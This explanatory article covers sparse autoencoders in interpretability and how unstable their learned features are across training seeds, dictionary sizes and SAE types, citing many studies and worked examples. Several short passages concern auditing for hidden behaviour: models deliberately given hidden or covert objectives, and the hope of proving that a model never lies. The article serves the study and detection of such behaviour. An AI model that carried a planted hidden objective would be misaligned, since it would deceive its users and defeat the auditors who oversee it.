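# Instability of learned features across training seeds, dictionary sizes and model versions

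## What is a learned feature, and why would an auditor want it to be stable?

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside neural networks. They often train a small second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to break a model's internal activity into "features" that people can name, such as Korean text or legal citations. The features they get depend partly on things that have little to do with the model, such as the SAE's random seed or the number of features, and can change again when a developer updates the model. This instability is an open problem. It matters to auditors, the people and AI agents who examine a model for hidden or harmful behaviour, because several of their methods rely on finding the same feature again later.

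### Neurons, directions and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers for every token, called the activation vector. The list has 3,584 or 4,096 entries in the five open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, that Wu and Che examined in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026). In some parts of a network, each entry is the output of a single neuron, so the obvious way to interpret the vector is to ask what makes each neuron fire.

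A single neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of input, and researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text.

The leading explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set out in *Toy Models of Superposition*. On this account, a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, usually spanning many neurons. The activation vector is the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each multiplied by its strength. There are more concepts than dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles.

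A made-up layer with two neurons shows the consequence. Suppose the model uses the direction (1, 0) for citations, (0, 1) for Korean text and (0.6, 0.8) for HTTP requests. Korean text at strength 1.6 gives the activation (0, 1.6), and an HTTP request at strength 2 gives (1.2, 1.6). The second neuron has the same value in both cases, so it looks polysemantic. Reading both neurons together separates the two cases, unless a citation of strength 1.2 and Korean text of strength 1.6 fall on the same token. Their sum is also (1.2, 1.6). The scheme therefore works only if concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time and few coincide. (A real layer has thousands of dimensions and room for a great many directions that are nearly at right angles, so the overlaps can be far smaller than in this example.)

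Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained each network to compress synthetic features into fewer dimensions, such as five features into two, and then recover them. When the five features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. As the researchers made the features rarer, the network represented more of them, with some interference between them. The researchers said they did not know how much of this would carry over to real models.

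Bricken and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by building models with one concept per neuron. They concluded that this would not work for language models, because training can reward a neuron for responding to more than one feature. Suppose a neuron is either on or off, and four equally common features each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for either of the first two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. They therefore left the model as it was and tried to recover the directions after training.

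### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes in an activation vector and has to rebuild it from a few parts. In the notation of Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, the encoder and decoder are

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

and training minimises

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x)).$$

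Here x is the activation vector. The encoder computes a score for each latent by multiplying x by that latent's row of weights and adding a bias. The function σ then sets most of the scores to zero, which gives the latents' activations, f(x). Each latent also has a direction, which is its column of the decoder matrix. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's activation, then adds the results and a bias to produce the reconstruction x̂. The first term of the loss measures how far x̂ is from x. The second penalises too much activity in the latents, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. The set of directions is called the dictionary, and it usually contains many more directions than x has dimensions. For example, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons.

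The two-neuron layer shows why the penalty is there. Suppose the dictionary has three latents with the three directions above, the decoder's bias is zero, and the activation is (1.2, 1.6). The SAE can rebuild this activation exactly with citations at 1.2 and Korean text at 1.6, or with the HTTP latent alone at 2.0. Both codes have zero reconstruction error. If S is the sum of the activations and λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.28 for the first code and 0.20 for the second, so training favours the single latent. In effect, the penalty builds in an assumption that the explanation with less activity is right, so the SAE would misrepresent a token that really was a citation in Korean.

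Using the sum of activations as the penalty makes this an L1 SAE. Its designers would rather penalise L0, the number of active latents, but a count gives no useful gradient for training, so they use the sum as a workable substitute. As a side effect, the sum causes shrinkage, which makes activations too small. In the example, the loss is lowest when the HTTP latent activates at 1.95 instead of the correct 2.0, because the lower activation reduces the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. The decoder directions also need a fixed length, or the SAE could reduce its penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to compensate.

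Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty. Their TopK SAE keeps the k largest scores on each input, sets the rest to zero, and trains on reconstruction error alone. If the encoder rows in the example equal the decoder directions, the three scores are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. With k = 1, TopK keeps only the last, and the reconstruction is exact. TopK removes the pressure that causes shrinkage and lets the researcher choose the sparsity directly. In their tests, it also gave better reconstructions at the same sparsity. They scaled it to 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4. Two variants are also common. BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens get more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a separate firing threshold for each latent.

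### From latent to label

Neither loss measures whether the latents are meaningful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with k = 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a latent for every possible direction, and would be "completely structure-less and uninteresting". A low loss therefore doesn't prove that the latents correspond to anything the model uses.

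A latent is one encoder–decoder pair in one trained SAE. An underlying feature is a property that the model is supposed to represent, whether or not any latent captures it. Researchers can inspect latents but have to infer underlying features, and they have no agreed definition of an underlying feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and worked with the idea that a feature is a property that would have its own neuron in a sufficiently large network. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though they thought their own results leaned towards models really consisting of features.

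A new latent is identified only by a number. Because a dictionary can hold millions of latents, language models do most of the labelling. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens of web text through a model and recorded where each latent fired. For each latent, they then showed a second language model 40 short passages with the active tokens marked and asked what the passages had in common. One latent fired in "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", and its label began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". They put the cost of labelling a million latents this way at 200 dollars.

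Another call to a language model tests the label. In detection scoring, the model sees the label and a set of passages and tries to pick out the passages on which the latent fires. In fuzzing, it does the same for individual marked tokens, and in simulation it tries to predict how strongly the latent fires on each token. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) adds purity, which measures whether the latent's high activations are exclusive to the concept in the label.

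A label can score well and still mislead. In a case Gao and colleagues cite from earlier work, a neuron fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a label covering every use of "stop" scored highly. Labels also depend on which passages are used to write them. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on a latent's strongest examples tend to be clear but miss much of what the latent responds to, while labels based on an even sample across all strengths can be too broad to be useful. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* raises this problem with the name of a famous latent from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, "the Golden Gate Bridge feature", on the grounds that most of the text it fires on has nothing to do with the bridge. Some latents are easier to understand by their effects. Paulo and colleagues describe one that has no simple pattern in the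 text that triggers it but makes the model produce words related to reputation.

### The hope of a complete list

Much of the early interest in dictionaries came from a wish to make claims about everything a model might do. Elhage and colleagues wanted to "identify and enumerate over all features" in a model because a full list would make such claims possible. They expected even a safe model to have features for deception, since a model that represents the world will represent deceit as well. They wanted to be able to claim that no feature connected with deceptive behaviour takes part in certain circuits, the chains of features that carry out a particular computation.

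Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, gave the best-known version of the goal, the claim that "a model will never lie". This claim concerns the worst case, on inputs nobody has tried, whereas machine learning normally measures average performance on a known distribution of inputs. Olah suggested that with a complete set of features, researchers could check the features one by one instead of checking an endless supply of inputs. He called the idea vague and highly speculative.

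The argument also requires the list of units to be unique, complete and atomic. Leask and colleagues call such a list canonical. If the list is not unique, an auditor could draw different conclusions about the same circuit from two equally good lists and have no reason to prefer one. If it is incomplete, the feature that matters may be missing. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their 16-million-latent SAE, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with about a tenth of the computing power, which suggests how much the SAE missed. A unit is atomic if it has no smaller parts. A latent for French legal text is not atomic if the model represents French and legal text separately, and a dictionary of such compounds could split deception across many latents with innocuous names.

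In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) note that the hope seems to presuppose a unique, objective decomposition that SAEs can uncover. If there is no such decomposition, the "never" claim loses its basis.

### What an auditor does with a feature

Most everyday auditing asks for less than a canonical list. What has to stay the same depends on the job.

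An auditor may begin by searching for the mechanism behind a behaviour. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and compares how well an AI agent uncovers them with different tools, including SAEs. Wu and Che planted their own objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, and looked for the latent responsible. To succeed, an auditor needs only one dictionary with a suitable direction, and can test that direction immediately. Finding nothing is harder to interpret, because it is evidence that the mechanism is absent only if the direction would have appeared in the dictionary had the mechanism been there, and would appear again in another run.

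A latent's label describes a sample of text, and the auditor applies it to text outside that sample. This assumes that the latent fires on the same kinds of cases there.

Monitoring depends more on those cases, because an alarm is useful only if it goes off every time it should. A latent with a vague label can still be a good alarm. Whether it fires reliably depends partly on the design of the SAE. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) trained a TopK SAE with k = 64 on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Under TopK, a latent fires only if its score is among the k highest for that token, so the same score can make it fire on one token but not on the next. For classification, the researchers replaced this rule with a fixed threshold, which let them compute each latent independently of the others.

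Intervention depends mainly on the latent's decoder direction. To steer a model, an auditor adds a multiple of this direction to the activations and observes how the output changes. Steering doesn't depend on the latent's label or on when the latent would have fired by itself. Ablation removes a feature by subtracting the direction multiplied by the latent's current activation, so it also requires the latent to fire on the right inputs. If the latent doesn't fire on some inputs where the concept is present, ablation does nothing on those inputs.

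The most demanding use is carrying a label over to the next model. Labelling and checking a new dictionary for every release is slow, so Wu and Che propose doing most of that work once, on a panel of reference models. They assume that what activates a feature and what it means do "not change when a new target arrives". The feature's direction must be allowed to differ, since two models may not have activation vectors of the same length. Their method takes the firing cases from the reference models reading the same text and fits only the new model's directions. An auditor who instead trains a new dictionary on the new model must first work out which of its latents, if any, matches the old feature.

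## How is it decided that two dictionaries contain the same feature?

A latent's number has no meaning outside its own dictionary. Paulo and Belrose point out that shuffling an SAE's latents leaves every reconstruction unchanged, as long as each encoder row moves with its decoder direction. Two training runs would number their latents differently even if they learned identical features, so researchers have to pair up the latents before comparing the dictionaries.

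### Pairing latents by direction

Most studies compare decoder directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each latent in dictionary A with the latent in dictionary B that has the highest cosine similarity to it, so two latents in A can have the same partner. One-to-one matching gives every latent its own partner, using the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total similarity. Researchers then apply a threshold, usually 0.7. Latents at least that similar to their partners count as shared, and the rest are called orphans.

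Suppose two dictionaries have three latents each, with these similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| A3 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.30 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs A1 with B1, and both A2 and A3 with B2. All three similarities exceed the 0.7 threshold, so all three latents in A count as shared. One-to-one matching can use B2 only once. It pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, which gives the highest total similarity, 1.97. A3 is closer to B2 than A2 is, but pairing A3 with B2 would leave A2 with B3, at a similarity of 0.15, and lower the total to 1.85. A3's similarity to B3 is only 0.30, so A3 is an orphan and one-to-one matching finds two shared latents. At a threshold of 0.8, both methods count only A1 as shared.

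The answer can also depend on which dictionary the search starts from. Nearest-neighbour matching from B to A finds close partners for B1 and B2 but not for B3. Some researchers keep only mutual nearest neighbours, which here are A1 with B1 and A3 with B2. This again gives two shared latents, but they are not the same two.

Such conflicts seem to be uncommon in real dictionaries. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tried both methods on SAEs trained on GPT-2. Of the latents that either method matched, 97.8% were matched by both. Paulo and Belrose also found almost the same fraction of shared latents with either method.

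The threshold is harder to choose. Paulo and Belrose found that similarities after matching form two clusters, one high and one low, so a threshold between them is reasonable. But a cosine similarity of 0.7 is a loose standard, since it counts two directions as the same even when they are about 46 degrees apart. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the threshold, the share of latents that reliably reappeared fell for every type of SAE they tested, although the ranking of the types did not change.

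Comparing only decoder directions also ignores the encoder, which determines when a latent fires. Paulo and Belrose therefore run the one-to-one matching twice, once on encoder rows and once on decoder directions. They call a latent shared only if both matchings pair it with the same latent and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports this strict count alongside a looser measure, the share of latents whose nearest neighbour has a cosine similarity above 0.7, so readers can see how much the overlap depends on the definition.

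Another option is to run both SAEs on the same text and correlate the latents' activations, as Bricken and colleagues did. Leask and colleagues preferred decoder cosine because it takes less compute and reflects what a latent adds to the reconstruction. In two GPT-2 dictionaries, they found that the two measures mostly agreed above a cosine of 0.5, where one explained 87% of the variation in the other. Correlating activations also works between models whose activation vectors differ in length, where decoder cosine cannot be computed.

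### Scoring dictionaries and single latents

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed a score for whole dictionaries, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries of n latents each, with directions aᵢ and a′ⱼ, it is

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A,A') = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\pi}\,\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|\langle a_i,\,a'_{\pi(i)}\rangle|}{\|a_i\|\,\|a'_{\pi(i)}\|}.$$

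Here π is a one-to-one matching, and the maximum picks the best one. Dividing by the lengths makes the scale of the directions irrelevant, and the absolute value makes their sign irrelevant. Ignoring sign is a convention from independent component analysis, where signs are arbitrary, but it suits SAEs less well. SAE activations are normally never negative, so two latents with opposite directions push the reconstruction opposite ways, yet the formula could score them as a perfect match. The computation is also slow because its running time grows with the cube of n. Song and colleagues needed a few hours for dictionaries of 65,536 latents.

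In the example above, PW-MCC is 1.97/3, or about 0.66. Mean maximum cosine similarity, another common score, is the average of the nearest-neighbour similarities from A to B, which is 0.81 for the same two dictionaries. Neither average shows how many latents are shared. Three pairs at 0.66 each would also give a PW-MCC of 0.66, but none of them would count as shared at the usual threshold.

Song and colleagues tested PW-MCC on synthetic data with known true directions. When the dictionary had as many latents as there were true directions, PW-MCC tracked how well the SAEs recovered them. With 160 latents for 80 true directions, the SAEs scored 0.95 for recovery but only 0.77 for agreement with each other. The extra latents allowed several good candidates for the same true direction, and different runs learned different ones. A low PW-MCC is therefore weak evidence that the features are wrong.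 Song and colleagues add that a high PW-MCC does not show that explanations built on the features are faithful to the model.

For a single latent, comparing two runs gives only a yes or a no. Gerasimov and colleagues instead trained 96 SAEs with different seeds, took one as the anchor, and checked each of its latents against the other 95. The reappearance probability of latent i is estimated as

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_j\,\cos\!\big(e_i^{(0)},\,e_j^{(k)}\big)\ge 0.7\right],$$

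where N is 95, e⁽⁰⁾ᵢ is the latent's direction in the anchor, and e⁽ᵏ⁾ⱼ runs over the directions in run k. A latent with a close counterpart in 57 of the 95 runs gets 0.6. The researchers call a latent stable at 0.95 or above and unstable at 0.05 or below.

Few research groups can do 96 runs, and labels based on only a few runs are noisy. A latent with a 0.7 probability of appearing in any other run will appear in both of two other runs about half the time (0.7² = 0.49), and would then look perfectly stable. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) hints at this effect. It used a statistic computed on a single dictionary to predict which latents were stable. The chance that the statistic ranked a stable latent above an unstable one rose from 0.812 to 0.857 when the latents were labelled by comparison with four other runs instead of two.

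### What can inflate a score

Even random dictionaries have some similarity. Two random directions in hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to a right angle, but each latent is matched to the closest of thousands of candidates. Among m random directions in d dimensions, the highest cosine with a given direction is roughly √(2 ln m / d). This is about 0.16 for 32,768 latents in 768 dimensions, and higher in smaller layers. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* calculates this baseline precisely and reports scores as multiples of it. In a small transformer with 128 dimensions, trained on modular arithmetic, the mean maximum cosine similarity between runs levelled off at 0.73. This was 2.44 times the random value, which implies a baseline of about 0.30.

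Researchers who look only at the loss can miss that two dictionaries match hardly better than random ones. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at ICML in 2026, examines SAEs trained with limited computing power on a stored set of activations. Reconstruction could look finished while the similarity of decoder directions between runs was still within 1.5% of the value for random dictionaries. Longer training brought the directions closer together, but agreement in activations and function lagged behind.

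Similarity measured partway through training can instead be misleadingly high. Liu saw similarity jump to 0.888 at epoch 10 in runs that reset "dead" latents (those that had stopped firing), but similarity later fell below the level of runs without resets. Liu attributes the jump to the training procedure, not to anything the SAEs had learned.

As a baseline, *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve differential equations, scores two random dictionaries of the same size as the trained ones. It reports the correlation of activations separately. As a stricter control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and most of the stable latents disappeared. Automatic labels did not reveal the difference, because latents from the random model could still get high detection scores.

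Comparing with a random dictionary will not reveal every problem. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) examined what happens when activations are not centred, meaning that their average is far from zero. For example, if every activation in a layer includes the offset (3, 0, 0), two groups of activations might have their centres at (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1). The cosine between these centres is 0.9. Without the offset, they are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are at right angles. Brzozowski and Chung found the same effect when they clustered activations from a layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The average cosine similarity among the cluster centres was 0.362 before centring and 0.002 after. In a vision model, it fell from 0.298 to −0.001.

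This problem affects dictionaries whose directions start at such centres or must stay near them, as in archetypal SAEs. An ordinary SAE is less likely to be affected, because it starts from random directions and has a decoder bias that can absorb the offset. Randomly pairing latents from the two trained dictionaries would reveal the problem, since even unrelated latents would look similar, whereas a comparison with random dictionaries would miss it because they have no offset.

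### When runs are not independent

A seed usually controls both the SAE's initial weights and the order of the training data. Researchers often vary only one of them. Paulo and Belrose, Song and colleagues, and Gerasimov and colleagues changed the initial weights but kept the data order fixed. This isolates the effect of the weights, but it may understate how much two fully independent runs would differ.

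Changing only the data order can still have a large effect. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), two runs with the same initial weights and different data orders matched on 30.0% of their features after about 200 million training activations. Runs with different initial weights matched on 19.8%. Overlap fell during training for the runs that started out identical and rose for those that started with nothing in common.

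Brzozowski and Chung use this contrast to separate stability, which is agreement at the end of training, from stabilization, which is convergence from different starting points. Two runs can agree at the end because they started with the same directions and never moved far. They recommend plotting the distance between runs throughout training. If the distance starts high and falls, something in the data is making the runs converge. If it starts at zero, the comparison doesn't test for convergence.

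It can be hard to establish whether released dictionaries were initialised with different seeds. Gemma Scope is Google DeepMind's widely used public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose report, citing personal communication with DeepMind's interpretability team, that every SAE in the collection was initialised with the same seed. But Noël (2026) writes in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* that every public suite varies the seed along with width and sparsity. Until someone resolves this conflict, agreement between two Gemma Scope dictionaries is doubtful evidence that independent runs would agree.

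### Does a matched latent behave the same way?

Two latents can have identical decoder directions and still fire on different inputs. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tests an extreme case with SAEs trained on the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li copied each SAE and shuffled the encoder rows among the latents, leaving the decoder directions unchanged. Every latent still had a perfect decoder match, but none of the 640 pairs Li tested had similar effects on the model.

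Li ablates a latent, separately ablates its match in an SAE from another seed, and compares the two changes in the model's output. A pair passes if the difference between the changes is at most half the size of the first latent's effect (a relative squared error of at most 0.25). Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the dictionary size. None passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions. In the setting with the lowest pass rate, 208 of the 512 pairs with both encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 failed.

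A formula in the same paper helps explain why. At the layer where the ablation happens, before the rest of the model has processed the change, the error is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

where c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the cosine between the two latents' activations across the images, and r is the ratio of their overall activation strengths. With equal strengths, a decoder cosine of 0.95 and an activation cosine of 0.6, the error is 0.86, far above the limit. Even if the two latents always fire together, the decoder cosine has to be at least 0.87 for the error to fall to 0.25. At this layer, then, a pair that only just meets the usual 0.7 threshold can never pass.

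Li found that this calculation, which takes less compute than the full test, predicted the full test's result well, with 23 to 34 errors per 2,560 pairs, compared with 57 to 86 for a rule based on encoder and decoder cosines. One pair had an error of only 0.178 at the layer but failed the full test even on new images, so the later layers can occasionally amplify a small difference. To check whether a feature might be spread over several latents in the second SAE, Li also tried replacing the single match with a combination of latents. This helped with very few of the pairs with low cosines.

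Noël tested whether matched latents in language models fire most strongly at the same place in a text. He paired mutual nearest neighbours from Gemma Scope dictionaries for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, keeping pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.7. In two comparisons, with median cosines of 0.90 and 0.87, the paired latents had their strongest activation on the same token only 42.7% and 38.8% of the time. Even among pairs with cosines above 0.9, the figure was at most 60.2%.

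These numbers may overstate how much the latents differ. A latent typically fired at around a hundred positions, so a tiny change in activation could swap the top two. Noël also compared each latent's six strongest positions, and paired latents shared a little over half of them on average. That is far more than chance would produce, but too little to assume that paired latents would get the same label if each were labeled from its own top examples.

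Many researchers measure what a latent does by ablating it only at the token where it fires most, and this choice of position affects the result. Noël trained six SAEs from the same initial weights, with small differences in the training settings, and compared the effects of latents that had the same number in each. When each SAE was measured at its own top positions, disagreement between SAEs about individual latents made up 7.6% of the variance for Gemma 2 2B and 11.9% for Gemma 3 1B. At shared positions, it fell to 0.0% and 2.4%, though another reasonable choice of shared positions left 6.3% for Gemma 3 1B. The comparison covers only latents that fired at a common position in all six SAEs. It also assumes that latents with the same number remained the same feature. That may not hold, because runs with shared initial weights can drift far apart, although Noël's training runs were much shorter.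 Within those limits, much of the apparent disagreement came from measuring the latents on different tokens.

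## How much of a dictionary changes when only the random seed changes?

Retraining a TopK SAE on the same model and text with a new seed typically recovers 30% to 75% of its latents, depending on the SAE and on what counts as a match. Most of the evidence comes from three studies, whose results differ on which type of SAE is the most stable.

### Three measurements

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on Pythia 160M. The SAEs take as input the output of a feedforward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. Under a strict definition, which requires encoder and decoder cosine similarities to both be at least 0.7, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents.

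The researchers then trained seven more SAEs and looked for latents that appeared in only one run. With nine runs, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. If that extrapolation holds, some latents would stay unique however many runs they added. On the much larger Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of 131,072 latents shared only 30% of their latents.

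These percentages are less precise than they look. An earlier blog post from EleutherAI, the research group behind the paper, gave 53% where the paper gives 42%, for two SAEs of the same size on the same block of the same model. The post also reported 35% unmatched latents after three runs, while the paper reported that figure after nine. Neither text explains the difference.

Song and colleagues (2025; published at ACL 2026) were more optimistic than Paulo and Belrose, who had concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but not a universal list of features. Song and colleagues trained seven types of SAE on Pythia 160M, with 16,384 latents, 500 million tokens and three seeds per setting. TopK had the highest PW-MCC, 0.82. It also came first on Gemma 2 2B, with 0.79, using 65,536 latents and two seeds. They took these scores as evidence that high consistency is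 attainable.

The 96 runs by Gerasimov and colleagues give the most detailed picture. Each TopK SAE had 16,384 latents and k = 64, and trained on a billion tokens' worth of activations from the middle of GPT-2. The average reappearance probability was about 0.75. About 52% of latents were stable (back in at least 95% of the other runs) and 10% were unstable (back in at most 5%). The remaining 38% came back in some runs and not in others. (Another table in the same paper gives 45% stable and 8% unstable for the same layer and dictionary size.)

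An average of 0.75 also means that any other single run contains counterparts for about three quarters of the latents, well above the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found. Model choice and dictionary size don't explain the gap. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on a version of Pythia 160M, between 53% and 57% were stable at each of three layers. Paulo and Belrose's stricter definition, which also compares encoders, may explain part of the gap. The two groups also took activations from different places, with Gerasimov and colleagues using the residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its output.

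### What the unstable latents do

A dictionary would be a poor guide to the model if its unstable latents carried much of the information. To test whether they do, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random sets of latents and measured how much explained variance fell. Stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, so they switched off four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the unstable latents hardly changed explained variance, while removing a quarter as many stable ones lowered it much more. They found the same pattern in GPT-2's next-token predictions when they put the altered reconstructions back into the model.

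This test averages over ordinary text, so a latent that matters a great deal on only a few inputs would barely affect the result. The test therefore shows that unstable latents contribute little overall, but it doesn't show that each one is unimportant.

Labels of unstable latents mostly described spelling, such as "the substring 'wr' at the start of words". Labels of stable latents more often described how words are used, such as the phrase "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Among labels with a detection score above 0.7, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of those for unstable latents and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0% respectively. After seeing 100 labelled examples, GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable from their labels alone with 88% accuracy.

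Some of the latents that fail to reappear are easy to interpret. Paulo and Belrose labelled the latents of two SAEs and tested each label on 100 passages where the latent fired and 100 where it did not. The average detection score was 0.72, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Latents found in more runs tended to score higher, but many found in only one run also scored well. One latent that did not reappear had a label about definite articles and other words common in formal and legal language, and it scored 0.91. The latent paired with it in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.27 and a vague label about punctuation and short connecting words, which scored 0.46. An auditor who had trained with the second seed might never have seen a latent for that legal language.

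A good label is therefore weak evidence that a latent will reappear. The control with a randomly initialised GPT-2 is stronger support for this, because labels scored well there although few latents were stable. Gerasimov and colleagues replaced only the trained weights, so the agreement between runs on the trained GPT-2 must come largely from what the model had learned. But they compared whole dictionaries, so the control doesn't prove that any particular stable latent corresponds to something the model uses.

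### Frequency, dictionary size, sparsity and training length

Latents that fire often are more likely to reappear. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M, the average similarity of matched pairs rose from 0.51 for the 127 rarest latents, which fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens, to 0.96 for the 33 most frequent, which fired at least 26,700 times. About 10,000 of the roughly 16,000 latents fired between 54 and 1,200 times per million tokens, and their average similarity was 0.84.

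How often an individual latent fires does not reliably predict whether it will appear in other runs. Paulo and Belrose also found that the most frequent latents appeared in all their runs and the least frequent in only one. Between these extremes, many orphans fired more often than latents found in every run.

Larger dictionaries usually have a smaller share of reproducible latents. Paulo and Belrose saw this on Pythia 160M. Consistent with this pattern, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) later reported that an average of 93.3% of latents, or 14 out of 15, matched across five seeds in a dictionary of only 15 latents on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. On Gemma 2 2B, Gerasimov and colleagues found a lower share of stable latents with 65,536 latents than with 16,384 at all three layers they tested.

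The number of stable latents still grew. At layer 7, for example, the stable share fell from 65% to 59%, but the count rose from about 10,700 to 38,500. An auditor using a larger dictionary can therefore find many more reproducible features, but a larger share of the dictionary may not reappear with a different seed.

The pattern has exceptions, so results from one layer may not hold at the next. At layer 4 of GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the same increase in size raised the stable share from 34% to 39% and cut the unstable share from 22% to 9%. At one layer of Pythia 160M, the unstable share jumped from 6% to 47%, and the paper does not explain why.

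Allowing more latents to be active also tends to reduce overlap. In Gerasimov and colleagues' TopK SAEs, raising k from 32 to 80 cut the stable share from 62% to 50% and raised the unstable share from 5% to 12%. Explained variance also rose, from 0.862 to 0.902, so a researcher who chooses k by reconstruction alone will tend to choose a less reproducible dictionary.

The smallest k does not always give the most consistent features, though. Song and colleagues tried values from 20 to 640 and found that PW-MCC was highest at k = 20 on Pythia 160M but at k = 80 on Gemma 2 2B. They also trained SAEs on synthetic data in which 8 of 40 true directions were active at a time. Recovery of the true directions was best at k = 8 and fell faster below that value than above it. With too few active latents, the SAE has to merge some directions or leave them out.

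Gerasimov and colleagues varied training length from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell early and then levelled off near 8%, while the stable share kept rising slowly. In this setting, more training would probably not remove the remaining instability.

A dictionary's reconstruction can approach its final quality long before its features stabilize. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemma 2 2B SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. By 25 million tokens, reconstruction was generally very close to the reference. Under the strict definition, however, the BatchTopK SAEs shared 2% of their latents with the reference at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million.

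This experiment varied the amount of data and was not designed to test seeds. In two of the three matched pairs the paper gives as examples, the latent has the same number in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different weights, so shared starting weights may have raised the overlap.

### Is TopK less stable than L1?

Paulo and Belrose compared several types of SAE on GPT-2 and found that L1 SAEs overlapped more across seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at the same sparsity. They also cite earlier work in which small L1 SAEs on GPT-2 shared more than 90% of their latents across seeds. Song and colleagues instead found that L1 had the lowest PW-MCC of the seven types they compared, both on Pythia 160M (0.47, against 0.82 for TopK) and on Gemma 2 2B (0.57, against 0.79).

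Gerasimov and colleagues' results on GPT-2 favour L1 on stability and TopK on reconstruction:

| SAE type | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

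Worse reconstruction accounts for at most part of L1's advantage in stability. The L1 SAE with 91 active latents explains almost the same share of the variance as the TopK SAE with 32, and it still has more stable latents. JumpReLU is also more stable than TopK when both have an explained variance of 0.902, although it uses a few more active latents.

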